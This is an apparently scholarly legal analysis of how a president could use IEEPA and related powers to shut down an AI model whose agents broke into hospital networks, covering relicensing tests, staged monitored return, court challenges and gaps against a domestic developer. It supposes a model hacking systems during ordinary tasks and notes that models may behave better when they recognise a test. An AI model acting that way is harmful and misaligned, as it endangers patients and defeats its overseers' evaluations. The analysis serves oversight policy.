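OFAC already has a procedure for removing sanctions. The sanctioned party can argue that the reasons for the sanctions no longer apply, or propose steps that would remove those reasons, and OFAC must answer in writing. For example, Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019) reports that Rusal and two affiliates cut Deripaska's stake, ended his control, and agreed to continuing audits, certifications and reports.

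A faulty model needs a technical test, and officials could easily set one that nobody can pass. BIS rejected Kaspersky's proposed safeguards partly because none was "completely effective". A similar standard, like the reported demand in June for safeguards that nobody could bypass, would keep the hospital-hacking model off forever. A more workable test could read:

> The Secretary must license the repaired model for limited public use when [testing body] certifies that (1) on a set of realistic tasks, the original version again tried to break into computer systems; (2) on 300,000 tasks of the same kind, the repaired version did not try to; (3) testers who asked the repaired version for help with such break-ins got no more help than other publicly available models would give; and (4) in an unannounced drill, the operator stopped every running copy within ten minutes. The Secretary must decide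 within five business days of the certificate and give written reasons for any refusal.

The first item is included because a clean result means little if the tasks would not have exposed the fault in the original model. This item does not require anyone to explain the fault, since the engineers may never fully understand it. The third item covers users who ask for an attack, and it compares the model with others because some help is probably available elsewhere.

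The figure of 300,000 comes from a standard calculation. If a model breaks into a system on a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without doing so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 300,000 tasks without a break-in, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. The 400 chips in the testing license could run 3,000 agents at once, so at ten minutes a task, the test would take about 17 hours.

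But one in 100,000 is not very reassuring for a popular service. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 100 break-ins a day. Models can also recognize that they are in a test and behave better than they otherwise would. The model should therefore return in stages, with the operator and an outside monitor watching for break-ins:

| Stage | Tasks per day | Clean tasks by the end of the stage | Highest likely rate | Break-ins per day at that rate in full service |
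|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 days at 1 percent of full service | 100,000 | 3.3 million | About 1 in 1 million | About 9 |
| 30 days at 10 percent | 1 million | 33.3 million | About 1 in 11 million | About 1 |

These limits depend on the monitor noticing every break-in and on customers' tasks staying much the same. A single break-in would stop the process while the engineers looked for the cause.

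A specific license suits the staged return because the Secretary can revoke it immediately, without a new order from the president. Once the model has completed the last stage, the Secretary should remove it from the order, and the president can end the emergency if no other model is covered. The operator should still have to file any outstanding reports. For example, OFAC required companies that had used the Rusal licenses to report by February 11, 2019, two weeks after Rusal came off the sanctions list, according to Cleary Trade Watch.

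## Court challenges to the order

Lawsuits would probably begin the morning after the order takes effect. The order would stay in force until a judge suspended it, so the plaintiffs would have to ask for emergency relief. A judge would then have to rule on the request while investigators were still counting the affected hospitals.

### Who sues, and in which court

A suit over an AI order would go to an ordinary federal district court. The tariff cases belonged in a specialist trade court only because they arose out of changes to the tariff schedule, as the Supreme Court explained in a footnote. Someone suing a federal official can usually choose between Washington, the district where the events happened or the property is located, and, for US residents, their home district.

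| Plaintiff | Likely court | Best argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, Case A | Washington or eastern Virginia | The order restricts exports of information | A foreign company has fewer constitutional rights |
| Operator, Case B | San Francisco, Washington or Texas | The foreign interest in the model is too slight | Its managers knew of the attacks and kept the model online |
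| Business customers | Washington or their home district | Free speech | Many can switch to another model |
| Cloud company | Washington, or where the servers are | The order exceeds the statute | It can rent the chips to others after three days |
| Staff | San Francisco | They need to work and be paid | The licenses already allow both |

In Case B, the developer's choice of court matters. Federal courts in Texas must follow *Van Loon*, the Tornado Cash ruling, which read "property" narrowly. Courts in San Francisco apply a test for injunctions that is somewhat easier to meet. The government would rather litigate in Washington, where it won the latest round of its dispute with Anthropic over military contracts.

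Customers can be better plaintiffs than the operator. In August 2020, a group of WeChat users challenged President Trump's order against the app, while its Chinese owner, Tencent, stayed out of court. The users were Americans with free speech rights of their own, and they won. A TikTok employee, Patrick Ryan, sued that month because he feared the order against TikTok would stop his wages. A few weeks later, the Commerce Department published its list of prohibited transactions, which expressly allowed wage payments.

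Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the closest example for AI. The company filed in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the directive. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company cannot regain the ground it loses during a suspension. MLex reported that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5.

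Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so Legion had nothing left to stop. No ruling on its claims seems to have been reported. The government could argue that the case was moot because there was no longer a live dispute. But a defendant who stops doing something after being sued normally has to show that it is "absolutely clear" the conduct won't recur. Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the controls, so Legion had a decent argument for continuing, though it had much less reason to pay lawyers once it had a working model.

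### What a judge can order in the first weeks

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within hours, on written statements alone. It generally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get because both sides submit evidence first, but it can last until the case ends.

The Supreme Court set out the usual test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. When the government is the defendant, the last two requirements merge. Courts in California and other western states also allow an injunction where the plaintiff raises only "serious questions"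 about the law, if the hardships sharply favor it.

*Winter* itself involved a claimed danger to national security. Environmental groups wanted the Navy to limit its use of sonar near whales during training off southern California. Senior officers explained under oath how the restrictions would affect the exercises. The Court accepted that the whales might suffer irreparable harm but held that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed it.

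Harm is "irreparable" if money paid later cannot fix it. Lost revenue usually does not qualify, but courts may treat it as irreparable in a suit against the federal government, because a company generally cannot recover lost profits from the government. The D.C. Circuit did so in April 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The operator could probably show irreparable harm in both Case A and Case B.

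### Weighing a catastrophe against lost revenue

Judge Richard Posner once wrote the choice as a formula, in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the injunction if

*P* × *L* > (1 − *P*) × *D*,

where *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win the case, *L* is what it loses if the judge wrongly refuses, and *D* is the damage if the judge wrongly grants. Few judges do the arithmetic, but the formula shows how the strength of the legal claim affects the amount of danger the government has to prove.

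Suppose the developer in Case B loses $20 million a day, and the judge needs 28 days to rule. Then *L* is $560 million.

| Chance that the developer wins | Damage the government must show |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | More than $140 million |
| 50 percent | More than $560 million |
| 70 percent | More than $1.3 billion |

A 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, cost its parent company about $3 billion. If restarting the model carried a 20 percent chance of an attack on that scale within the 28 days, *D* would be $600 million. That would narrowly justify leaving the order in place if the legal claim against it had even odds of success, but not if the claim were strong. The figure excludes possible patient deaths, which would weigh more with a judge than the money. The government also cannot rely on the word "catastrophe", because a judge needs some idea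 of how likely the harm is, and intrusions that have already happened are by far the best evidence of that.

Two courts did this weighing differently in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. After Anthropic refused to loosen its contract terms for the military, the government designated it a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, 2026.

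On April 8, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the designations, without deciding who was likely to win. The panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. It also held against Anthropic a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. An operator that tells investors a shutdown is a minor setback can expect the government to quote that statement in court.

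In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the other measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), found no evidence that the measures would avert any specific, articulable risk. The government had feared that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation, but Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the military had deployed it.

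The government's case in the imagined crisis is far stronger than the case Lin rejected, because the break-ins have happened and server logs record them. It is weaker than its case in Washington in one respect, because there the government was choosing its own supplier, while the AI order would also cut off the operator's private customers.

### Evidence that only the judge sees

If a determination under IEEPA relies on classified information, 50 U.S.C. 1702(c) allows the government to give that information to the judge alone. The operator and its lawyers then have to answer evidence they cannot read. The subsection covers only classified information, so it would not let officials hide ordinary hospital records or cloud logs because they are embarrassing. It also does not create a right to judicial review.

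Classified evidence is of limited use in defending an order. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court in San Francisco let OFAC rely on classified material against an Oregon charity, but held that OFAC should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it did not use the classified evidence the government had offered, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was glad it had not.

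The public evidence should therefore be enough to win the case. A secret annex might add how investigators traced an account to a foreign intelligence service, but a judge who sees only conclusions in the public file may suspect that there is no evidence behind them. In the WeChat case, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found considerable evidence that China posed a general threat, but only modest evidence about WeChat itself.

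### The claim that the order exceeds IEEPA

Both operators would first argue that the order exceeds the statute because the threat isn't foreign, no foreigner has a sufficient interest in the property, and the order restricts information that Congress exempted. Courts have generally declined to second-guess a president's declaration of an emergency, but they do ask whether the measures fit the statute. In May 2025, for example, the trade court struck down the tariffs imposed over drug trafficking partly because they did not "deal with" that threat. An order that turns off the machines doing the hacking would clearly meet that requirement.

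The government's best precedent on foreign interests is *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002). OFAC had frozen the assets of an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity argued that an American corporation owned the money, so no foreigner had an interest in it. The federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed, reasoning that a person can have an interest in property under IEEPA by benefiting from it as well as by holding legal title, and that the charity held its funds for the benefit of people abroad.

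The developer in Case B could distinguish that ruling fairly easily, because a charity holds its money for others, while a software company holds its servers for itself and sells access to them. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, Texas or Washington. Still, the statute covers "any interest", and the government could argue that foreign customers have one in the servers because they have contracts for a service that runs on them.

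In Case A, the government should win on the compute and operator clauses because a foreign company rents the machines and owns the weights. In Case B, it has a slightly better than even chance on those clauses. In both cases, courts will likely strike down the ban on sending weights abroad if it rests on IEEPA alone. The TikTok rulings of 2020 give the operators a respectable argument against the rest of the order.

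### The major questions argument

The operators would also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court has used it against the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

In the tariff case, the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine had only three votes, but it contains language useful to an AI company. Roberts refused the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect. He also rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, but left the question open for "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

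The other six justices' votes don't help an AI company much. Justice Kagan, with Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary reading of the statute settled the case without the doctrine. The three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute like this one. To get a majority, the company would have to persuade at least two justices from outside Roberts's group.

A challenger would also have to show that the order resembles the tariffs, and on most points it doesn't. Roberts relied on the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, but he noted that presidents had regularly used it for other purposes. The main one is forbidding dealings in foreign property. The government had said the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, while stopping one model might cost its developer a few billion. The tariffs also involved the power to tax,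 which the Constitution gives only to Congress.

The argument should fail in Case A. It is stronger in Case B, because no president has used IEEPA to shut off an American company's main product on the basis of its contracts with foreign customers. A judge could reasonably ask whether Congress meant to give the president that power over nearly every large American company, since most of them have foreign customers. The government would reply that the order covers one model, for a limited time, because of particular attacks. The same argument would be much stronger against a standing program for licensing AI models under IEEPA.

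### Free speech

On September 19, 2020, the day before Commerce's WeChat bans were to start, Judge Beeler suspended them nationwide. She found that the users who sued had raised serious questions about whether the bans violated the First Amendment. Many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat, because their relatives in China used it and the Chinese government blocked most alternatives. The U.S. government also had narrower options, such as banning the app from official devices.

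The Supreme Court later ruled the other way in *TikTok v. Garland*. In 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it. The company and its users argued that this would silence 170 million Americans. On January 17, 2025, the justices unanimously upheld the law. They assumed that it burdened speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, a test for laws that do not target what people say. A law passes this test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to. The Court held that the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China was enough to justify the law.

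The TikTok ruling gives the government limited help. The justices called their decision narrow and deferred to a judgment that Congress had reached after years of study, whereas the president alone would issue an AI order, after one evening. The government's case for the AI order would be stronger in one respect, because the order would respond to something the model had already done rather than something it might do, as the TikTok law did with China.

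The government could also argue that the First Amendment hardly applies. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York closed an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure needed no First Amendment review because the state was targeting illegal conduct unrelated to books. Breaking into hospital networks is conduct of the same kind. Courts also have not settled whether a model's answers are anyone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were, at an early stage of a suit over a chatbot's alleged role in a teenager's death. But customers who use the model to write and to look things up have a better claim, since the First Amendment also protects people who receive information.

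Two earlier IEEPA cases show how an order could restrict too much speech. In 2020 and again in 2025, Trump authorized sanctions on people working for the International Criminal Court. American lawyers and human rights advocates who advised the court's prosecutors feared penalties for doing so. In January 2021 a judge in New York barred the government from enforcing the first order against four law professors. In July 2025 a judge in Maine blocked enforcement of the second against two advocates, finding that it restricted much more speech than its purpose required. Neither ruling lifted the sanctions on the officials. The specimen AI order avoids most of this problem by leaving advice out of its definition of computing services and protecting what people say about the model.

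A ban on publishing the weights is harder to defend because it is a prior restraint, which courts treat as the most suspect kind of speech restriction. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after others published similar material. A judge might accept that weights that can be used to hack hospitals are at least as dangerous as that article, but the developer would reply that the ruling came from a single trial court decades ago.

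The government also may not punish a company for what it has said, even with a power it otherwise has. Judge Lin found that it had done this to Anthropic. The president's post announcing the ban called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department kept negotiating with the company after portraying it as a saboteur. She contrasted this with an appeals court ruling earlier in 2026, in which stray hostile remarks did not invalidate an order with a genuine security basis. In the imagined crisis, the government could show that it would have acted whatever the company had said, but a few angry posts from the White House would make that much harder.

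The government should win the speech claim against the service bans in both cases. In Case A, the operator probably can't bring that claim itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Its American customers would have to bring it instead. In Case B, the developer has full First Amendment rights, and its claim against the ban on publication is strong.

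### Due process for frozen property

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles people to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes their property. A foreign company with no presence in the United States generally has no such right, but the operator in Case A keeps weights and leases servers in Virginia, so it probably has the right for that property. The developer in Case B certainly has the right.

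To decide whether the government had to give notice before acting, courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake, and what the government would lose by waiting. They accept that notice can defeat the purpose of an order. If OFAC warned a suspected terrorist group before freezing its bank account, the group could move the money, which Judge Lin and other judges call "asset flight". Model weights can be moved even faster than money. At ordinary data center speeds, an operator with an hour's warning could copy a trillion-weight model abroad four times. The government also has proof that officials told the managers about the attacks and asked them to stop, which is a kind of notice.

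The claim gets stronger with each day. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it. On August 18, 2026, the same court applied similar reasoning to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". It held that the government had to disclose its unclassified evidence first unless it had a particular reason for urgency.

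Hesai's victory was modest, though, because the court sent the listing back to the Pentagon without canceling it. A company that proves only a procedural error may therefore get a hearing but still be shut down.

Judge Lin gave Anthropic more because the errors went further. She thought a conversation with the company would have corrected the government's central mistake about its technology. Similarly, officials in an AI crisis might confuse the designated model with another one that the same accounts were using, and the operator's engineers could probably correct them in ten minutes.

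An order can easily reduce this risk by committing the government to give the operator the unclassified evidence within 24 hours, hold a meeting within three days, and issue a written decision two days after that. With such a schedule, the government should defeat this claim in both cases, but it deserves to lose if it tells the operator nothing for a month.

Full blocking would raise a further problem in Case B. *Al Haramain* held that freezing an American charity's assets was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, and that OFAC should have obtained a warrant. Freezing the developer's bank accounts would invite the same claim. An order that only prohibits listed transactions would not freeze those accounts.

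### Arbitrary action by an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice the agency must have considered the obvious alternatives and given its real reasons. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the act does not apply to the president. This is another reason for the president to name the model in the order instead of leaving that to the Secretary.

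The protection is incomplete because agencies still have to carry out the order. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products, but she ruled against eight agencies that had followed his directive, and against the Pentagon. When the Secretary adds a distilled model to the order or refuses a license, a court can review that decision as it would other agency decisions.

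Her criticisms of the Pentagon's file make a useful checklist. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that an official wrote one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. The law required the department to consider less intrusive measures, but the department merely asserted in the file that there were none. The government also changed its account of the danger. On March 17 an official swore that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but by March 24 he was discussing only the risk from future updates.

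A memo written overnight will be thin as well. Officials should finish it before the president signs, and it should record what they knew, when they learned it, and why they rejected narrower steps. For the hospital-hacking model, they rejected narrower steps because nobody knew which safeguard had failed. If they state that plainly, the memo can be two pages long. The claim would then be weak in both cases on the first night, but would become more serious once the Secretary began deciding applications.

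The other Anthropic case shows how much latitude a court may give the government. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2 to 1 to uphold the second designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Both rulings can stand partly because this case involved a different law from Lin's.

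Neither dispute is over. According to news reports, the government would probably fight Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington on October 13 to rehear the case it had lost. Anthropic argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress had described the threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the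 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### How far an injunction would reach

Judge Beeler's WeChat injunction protected everyone in the country, including people who had not sued. An injunction that broad would be harder to justify today. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief.

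This would help the government in lawsuits brought by customers. If one software company won, the judge could let the host run a single copy of the model for that company, on a few chips, while the ban continued for everyone else. The government could also ask for conditions, such as no agents and no internet connection.

It would help much less against the operator. The operator's injury is that it cannot sell access to the model, so complete relief means letting it serve all of its customers again. Even an injunction that covers only the operator would bring 20,000 chips back into use in Case A, or 70,000 in Case B.

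*CASA* also left open other routes to broad relief. Customers can bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Court also expressly did not decide whether judges may still vacate an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, as Lin did with the Pentagon's designation. That remedy applies to rules and notices from the Secretary but not to the president's order, which is another reason to put the essential bans in the order.

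### Whether an order that may fall can still do its work

Past cases give a rough idea of how long an order would last:

| Government action | First ruling suspending it | Days between | In force meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat order, August 6, 2020 | September 19, 2020 | 44 | No, the bans were due the next day |
| TikTok order, August 6, 2020 | September 27, 2020, in part | 52 | No, the first ban was due that night |
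| First IEEPA tariffs, February 1, 2025 | May 28, 2025, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold | 116 | Yes, until the Supreme Court ruled on day 384 |
| Sanctions order on the International Criminal Court, February 6, 2025 | July 18, 2025, for two people | 162 | Yes |
| Measures against Anthropic, February 27, 2026 | March 26, 2026, in California | 27 | Yes, in part |
| Second designation of Anthropic, March 3, 2026 | None; the government won on September 25 | | Yes |
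| Letter to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | None; Commerce withdrew it on day 18 | | Yes |

The TikTok and WeChat figures are misleading if taken alone. Commerce delayed the start of those bans, which gave the plaintiffs time to win injunctions just before the bans were due to begin. TikTok won its injunction nine days after it sued in Washington. An order that takes effect in an hour would not leave that time, and the plaintiffs would be asking a judge to restart a model that is already off. Judges are usually more reluctant to order a change than to leave things as they are.

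Courts can also act much faster than these cases suggest. In January 2017, a judge in Brooklyn blocked deportations under the first travel ban about a day after Trump signed it. Travelers were stuck at airports, and the government had little to say about any of them individually. A hospital whose patients suddenly needed the model might get a hearing just as quickly. The emergency license for hospitals therefore protects patients and also reduces the risk that a court will quickly block the order.

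If an injunction came after 27 days, as it did in California, the order would have kept the model off through the most dangerous period. By then investigators would have the logs, hospitals would have canceled the agents' passwords, and engineers might have a repair ready to test. But the order would not have lasted through the two 30-day stages of supervised return. The government could appeal at once and ask for a hold like the one that kept the tariffs in effect. Either way, it could offer to drop the order if the operator promised to finish the stages voluntarily. An operator facing lawsuits from hospitals might well accept.

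An order with a doubtful legal basis can therefore still achieve most of its purpose before a court rules against it. This is a reasonable cause for concern, because a president could use the same delay to shut down a company for a month over something trivial, knowing that a later defeat would have almost no consequence for the government. The company could hardly recover its lost sales, and if officials withdrew the order in time, a court might never rule on it. The June letter followed roughly that course.

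A court that catches officials using a power they didn't believe they had will also trust them less in the next emergency. And a ruling that foreign customers' contracts are not an "interest" in a model would bind later presidents, perhaps when the danger is worse. Officials who think the law is on their side should therefore ask for a quick decision. The D.C. Circuit heard full argument on Anthropic's designation 41 days after refusing to suspend it. The order could commit the government to accept a similar schedule and could expire after 60 days unless the president renews it with new findings.

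## Why the order fails against a purely domestic developer

In Cases A and B, the government and the operator would argue in court about how much the order can forbid. In Case C, the Ohio company could keep its model online because the order as drafted places no restrictions on the company.

The compute, operator and weights clauses apply only if a foreign country or national has an interest in the model, the machines that run it or a contract for access. Four Americans own the company, the company owns its 2,000 chips outright, and all 90 customers are American. Deleting the foreign-interest condition from the order would not help, because IEEPA contains the same condition.

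The declaration has a similar problem, because officials would have nothing to write in the specimen's blanks for the countries where investigators traced intrusions and for the foreigners with an interest. The president could still declare a national emergency, since the National Emergencies Act does not require a foreign threat, but that alone would not make IEEPA's powers available. The order would also have no dealings with foreigners to forbid, because the staff are all American too.

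Congress chose this limit. In March 1933, President Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act to close every bank in the country, and the same power could presumably have closed a domestic developer's data center. In 1977, Congress confined that act to wartime and gave presidents IEEPA, which requires a foreign connection, for other emergencies.

### Foreign links a drafter might try

Foreign-made chips give the order a slightly better link to a foreign interest than they first appear to. A factory in Taiwan keeps no interest in a chip it has sold, but a server also runs built-in software, some of which a foreign company may own and only license to the buyer. OFAC's regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", so the president could forbid Americans to run the model with that software, and the servers would have to stop.

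A court would very likely reject that argument. Although it fits the words of the statute, it would let a president switch off almost any computer, car or hospital scanner in the country. IEEPA's powers are also available only "to deal with" the declared threat, and the software has nothing to do with the break-ins.

A small foreign shareholder gives the government a foreign interest in the company's shares, but not in its model. Suppose a founder dies and leaves 2 percent of the company to a sister in Toronto. IEEPA sets no minimum size for a foreign interest, and she would benefit from the model's profits, much as people abroad benefited from the charity's funds in *Global Relief*. But the Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that a shareholder does not own the corporation's assets. The order could freeze her shares and dividends while the model kept running.

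Foreign users are the most promising link because one discovery could supply both a foreign threat and a foreign interest. The company turns away foreign customers, but a foreign group could have opened an account through an American shell company. Investigators should therefore keep checking who is behind the accounts, and the president can sign an order later if they find a foreign user. The order could forbid serving that customer. To shut the model off for everyone else, the government would have to argue that one account gives the foreign group an interest in machines that serve 90 customers. It would make the same argument in Case B, where there are far more foreign customers.

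Foreign staff would give an IEEPA order very little to act on. A Canadian engineer would have an interest in her wages and perhaps in stock options, but her employer would own the weights. An order could stop the company from paying her, which might remove someone who could repair the model. Export law would do slightly more, because the Commerce Department could bar her access to the weights by letter, but American customers would still have the service.

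The best argument that the threat is foreign is that foreign spies might steal the weights. The 2026 power grid order also rests on what foreign actors might do. But spies have no property interest in the weights before stealing them, and afterward would at most have an interest in the stolen copy. The order could try to forbid Americans to send the weights to foreigners, subject to the exemption for information. It could not easily justify cutting off insurers in Ohio from the model, because the weights are just as easy to steal from a disk when nobody is running them.

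A drafter might cite the spies as the threat and the shares owned by the sister in Toronto as the property. That satisfies each condition separately, but shutting down an American service because of her shares does nothing about the spying.

### Adding one foreign tie at a time

The table turns the Ohio company into something like the developer in Case B. Each row keeps the ties above it.

| Tie added | What the order could probably forbid | Could it stop the model for Americans? |
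|---|---|---|
| None (Case C) | Nothing | No |
| Foreign hackers with stolen American passwords turn out to be behind half the break-ins | Dealings with those hackers | No, the threat is now partly foreign but the property is not |
| The company hires 300 foreign nationals | Paying or employing them | Very unlikely |
| Foreign funds buy 20 percent of the shares | Trading those shares or paying dividends on them | Unlikely |
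| Foreign customers bring in 35 percent of revenue | Selling to those customers | Slightly more likely than not |
| An Irish subsidiary runs the model on its own chips | Letting the subsidiary run it | No more likely than before, but the order now covers the Irish copy |

Foreign customers make the biggest difference because their contracts are for use of the running model. The staff and shareholders have interests in the company's money, and an order covering that money does not shut down the model.

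Renting chips from an American cloud company would add no foreign interest, but it would make a shutdown more likely in practice, because the cloud company has less reason than the developer to resist a legally doubtful order.

### Cutting the tie and staying online

Foreign customers are also the easiest foreign tie for the developer to end. In Case B, officials tell the developer about the attacks at six in the evening, and the president might not sign an order until midnight. In the meantime, the managers could cancel every foreign contract and block those customers' accounts. The specimen order covers only interests that exist when the president signs it, so it would come too late to reach those contracts.

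A drafter could move the cutoff back to the time of the first call. But the statute's present-tense "has" would then be a bigger obstacle, because the developer was free to cancel its contracts at seven in the evening. The government could reply that former customers still have files on the servers and are waiting for refunds, but those foreign interests are in the files and money, not the model.

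The developer would have a strong financial reason to give up its foreign customers. If a full shutdown costs it $20 million a day and losses are proportional to revenue, cutting off only foreign customers costs $7 million a day and saves the other $13 million. But the American accounts behind half of the known break-ins would stay online, and foreign hackers could return by stealing an American customer's password.

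Anthropic could not do this in June 2026. It has since changed its privacy policy, presumably to comply with the directive, according to HSF Kramer. Even with permission to collect nationality data, a company would still have to ask millions of people for it, check their answers and find out who uses each business account. It could then comply within minutes with an order limited to foreigners and keep its domestic service running. The June letter gave every large developer a reason to build such a system.

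The two laws also differ on who counts as foreign. Export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, but IEEPA refers to a "national" of a foreign country, and an Indian citizen with a green card in Cleveland is still an Indian national. A developer that used the export rules to screen out foreign customers would therefore keep some whose contracts the government could cite under IEEPA. Those contracts probably give the government its best argument against a developer that has cut its other foreign ties. But the same argument would give the president power over nearly every American bank and phone company, so a judge might well resist it. It also wouldn't help the government in Case C, where all the customers are American companies.

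### Other powers that could stop the Ohio model

Several other powers do not depend on a foreign link:

| Power | Status on December 5, 2026 | Could it stop the model overnight? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | In force, but most of it expires on December 11 | Only on an untested reading |
| Section 606(c) of the Communications Act | In force, with no expiry date | Very unlikely |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | In force, with no expiry date | Possibly, through a judge |
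| Court injunction or search warrant | Available | Yes, if a judge agrees |
| Voluntary framework for advanced models | In effect since June | Only if the company cooperates |
| Inherent presidential power | Very limited since 1952 | Probably not lawfully |

Congress has been extending the Defense Production Act for short periods. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes a later extension to September 30, 2026. Congress then included another extension in a temporary spending law, which the House cleared on September 1, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law's text, printed in the *Congressional Record* (2026), moves the expiry date to December 11.

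Title I of the act lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work. LawAI suggests that officials could, in theory, order a company to prioritize something other than developing a dangerous model. In Columbus, they might order enough computing work, such as scanning hospital networks for damage, to occupy all 2,000 chips, which would leave the model with no machines to run on.

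The company would call this a pretext, with some justification. The act exists to get the government things it needs, and the company could offer to do the scanning on rented machines. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, but controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market requires a finding that it is "scarce and critical". That finding doesn't fit a model that officials want turned off, because they have no shortage of it. LawAI calls restrictive uses of this kind unprecedentedly aggressive and notes that no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The government also can't requisition the servers under the act, because Congress let that power expire in 1953.

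A pending bill would change little about this. It would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

Section 606(c) lets the president, after proclaiming a national emergency, close radio stations and certain devices that give off radio waves. LawAI thinks the definition of a device could arguably include most computers and servers. But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". If the government argued that a model able to plan a route makes its server a navigational aid, a judge would probably find the argument absurd, because Congress was thinking of signals that enemy aircraft could follow.

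The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Selling access to a model that breaks into hospitals while doing ordinary office work could meet that test, and the commission can ask a federal judge for an emergency injunction. It has also reached settlements that required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. The company would argue that the injured patients were never its customers. LawAI quotes the view that consumer protection law is an "awkward tool" for national security risks. Most of the commission's data security cases also ended in negotiated settlements, which take far longer than one night.

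A court order is probably the quickest lawful way to stop the Ohio model. The hospitals could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which allows injunctions. That law generally requires intentional access, and the company would say it never meant its agents to break in. That defense gets weaker once managers know about the attacks and leave the agents running. Ohio's attorney general could also ask a state judge to stop a public nuisance, which states can do without authorization from Congress.

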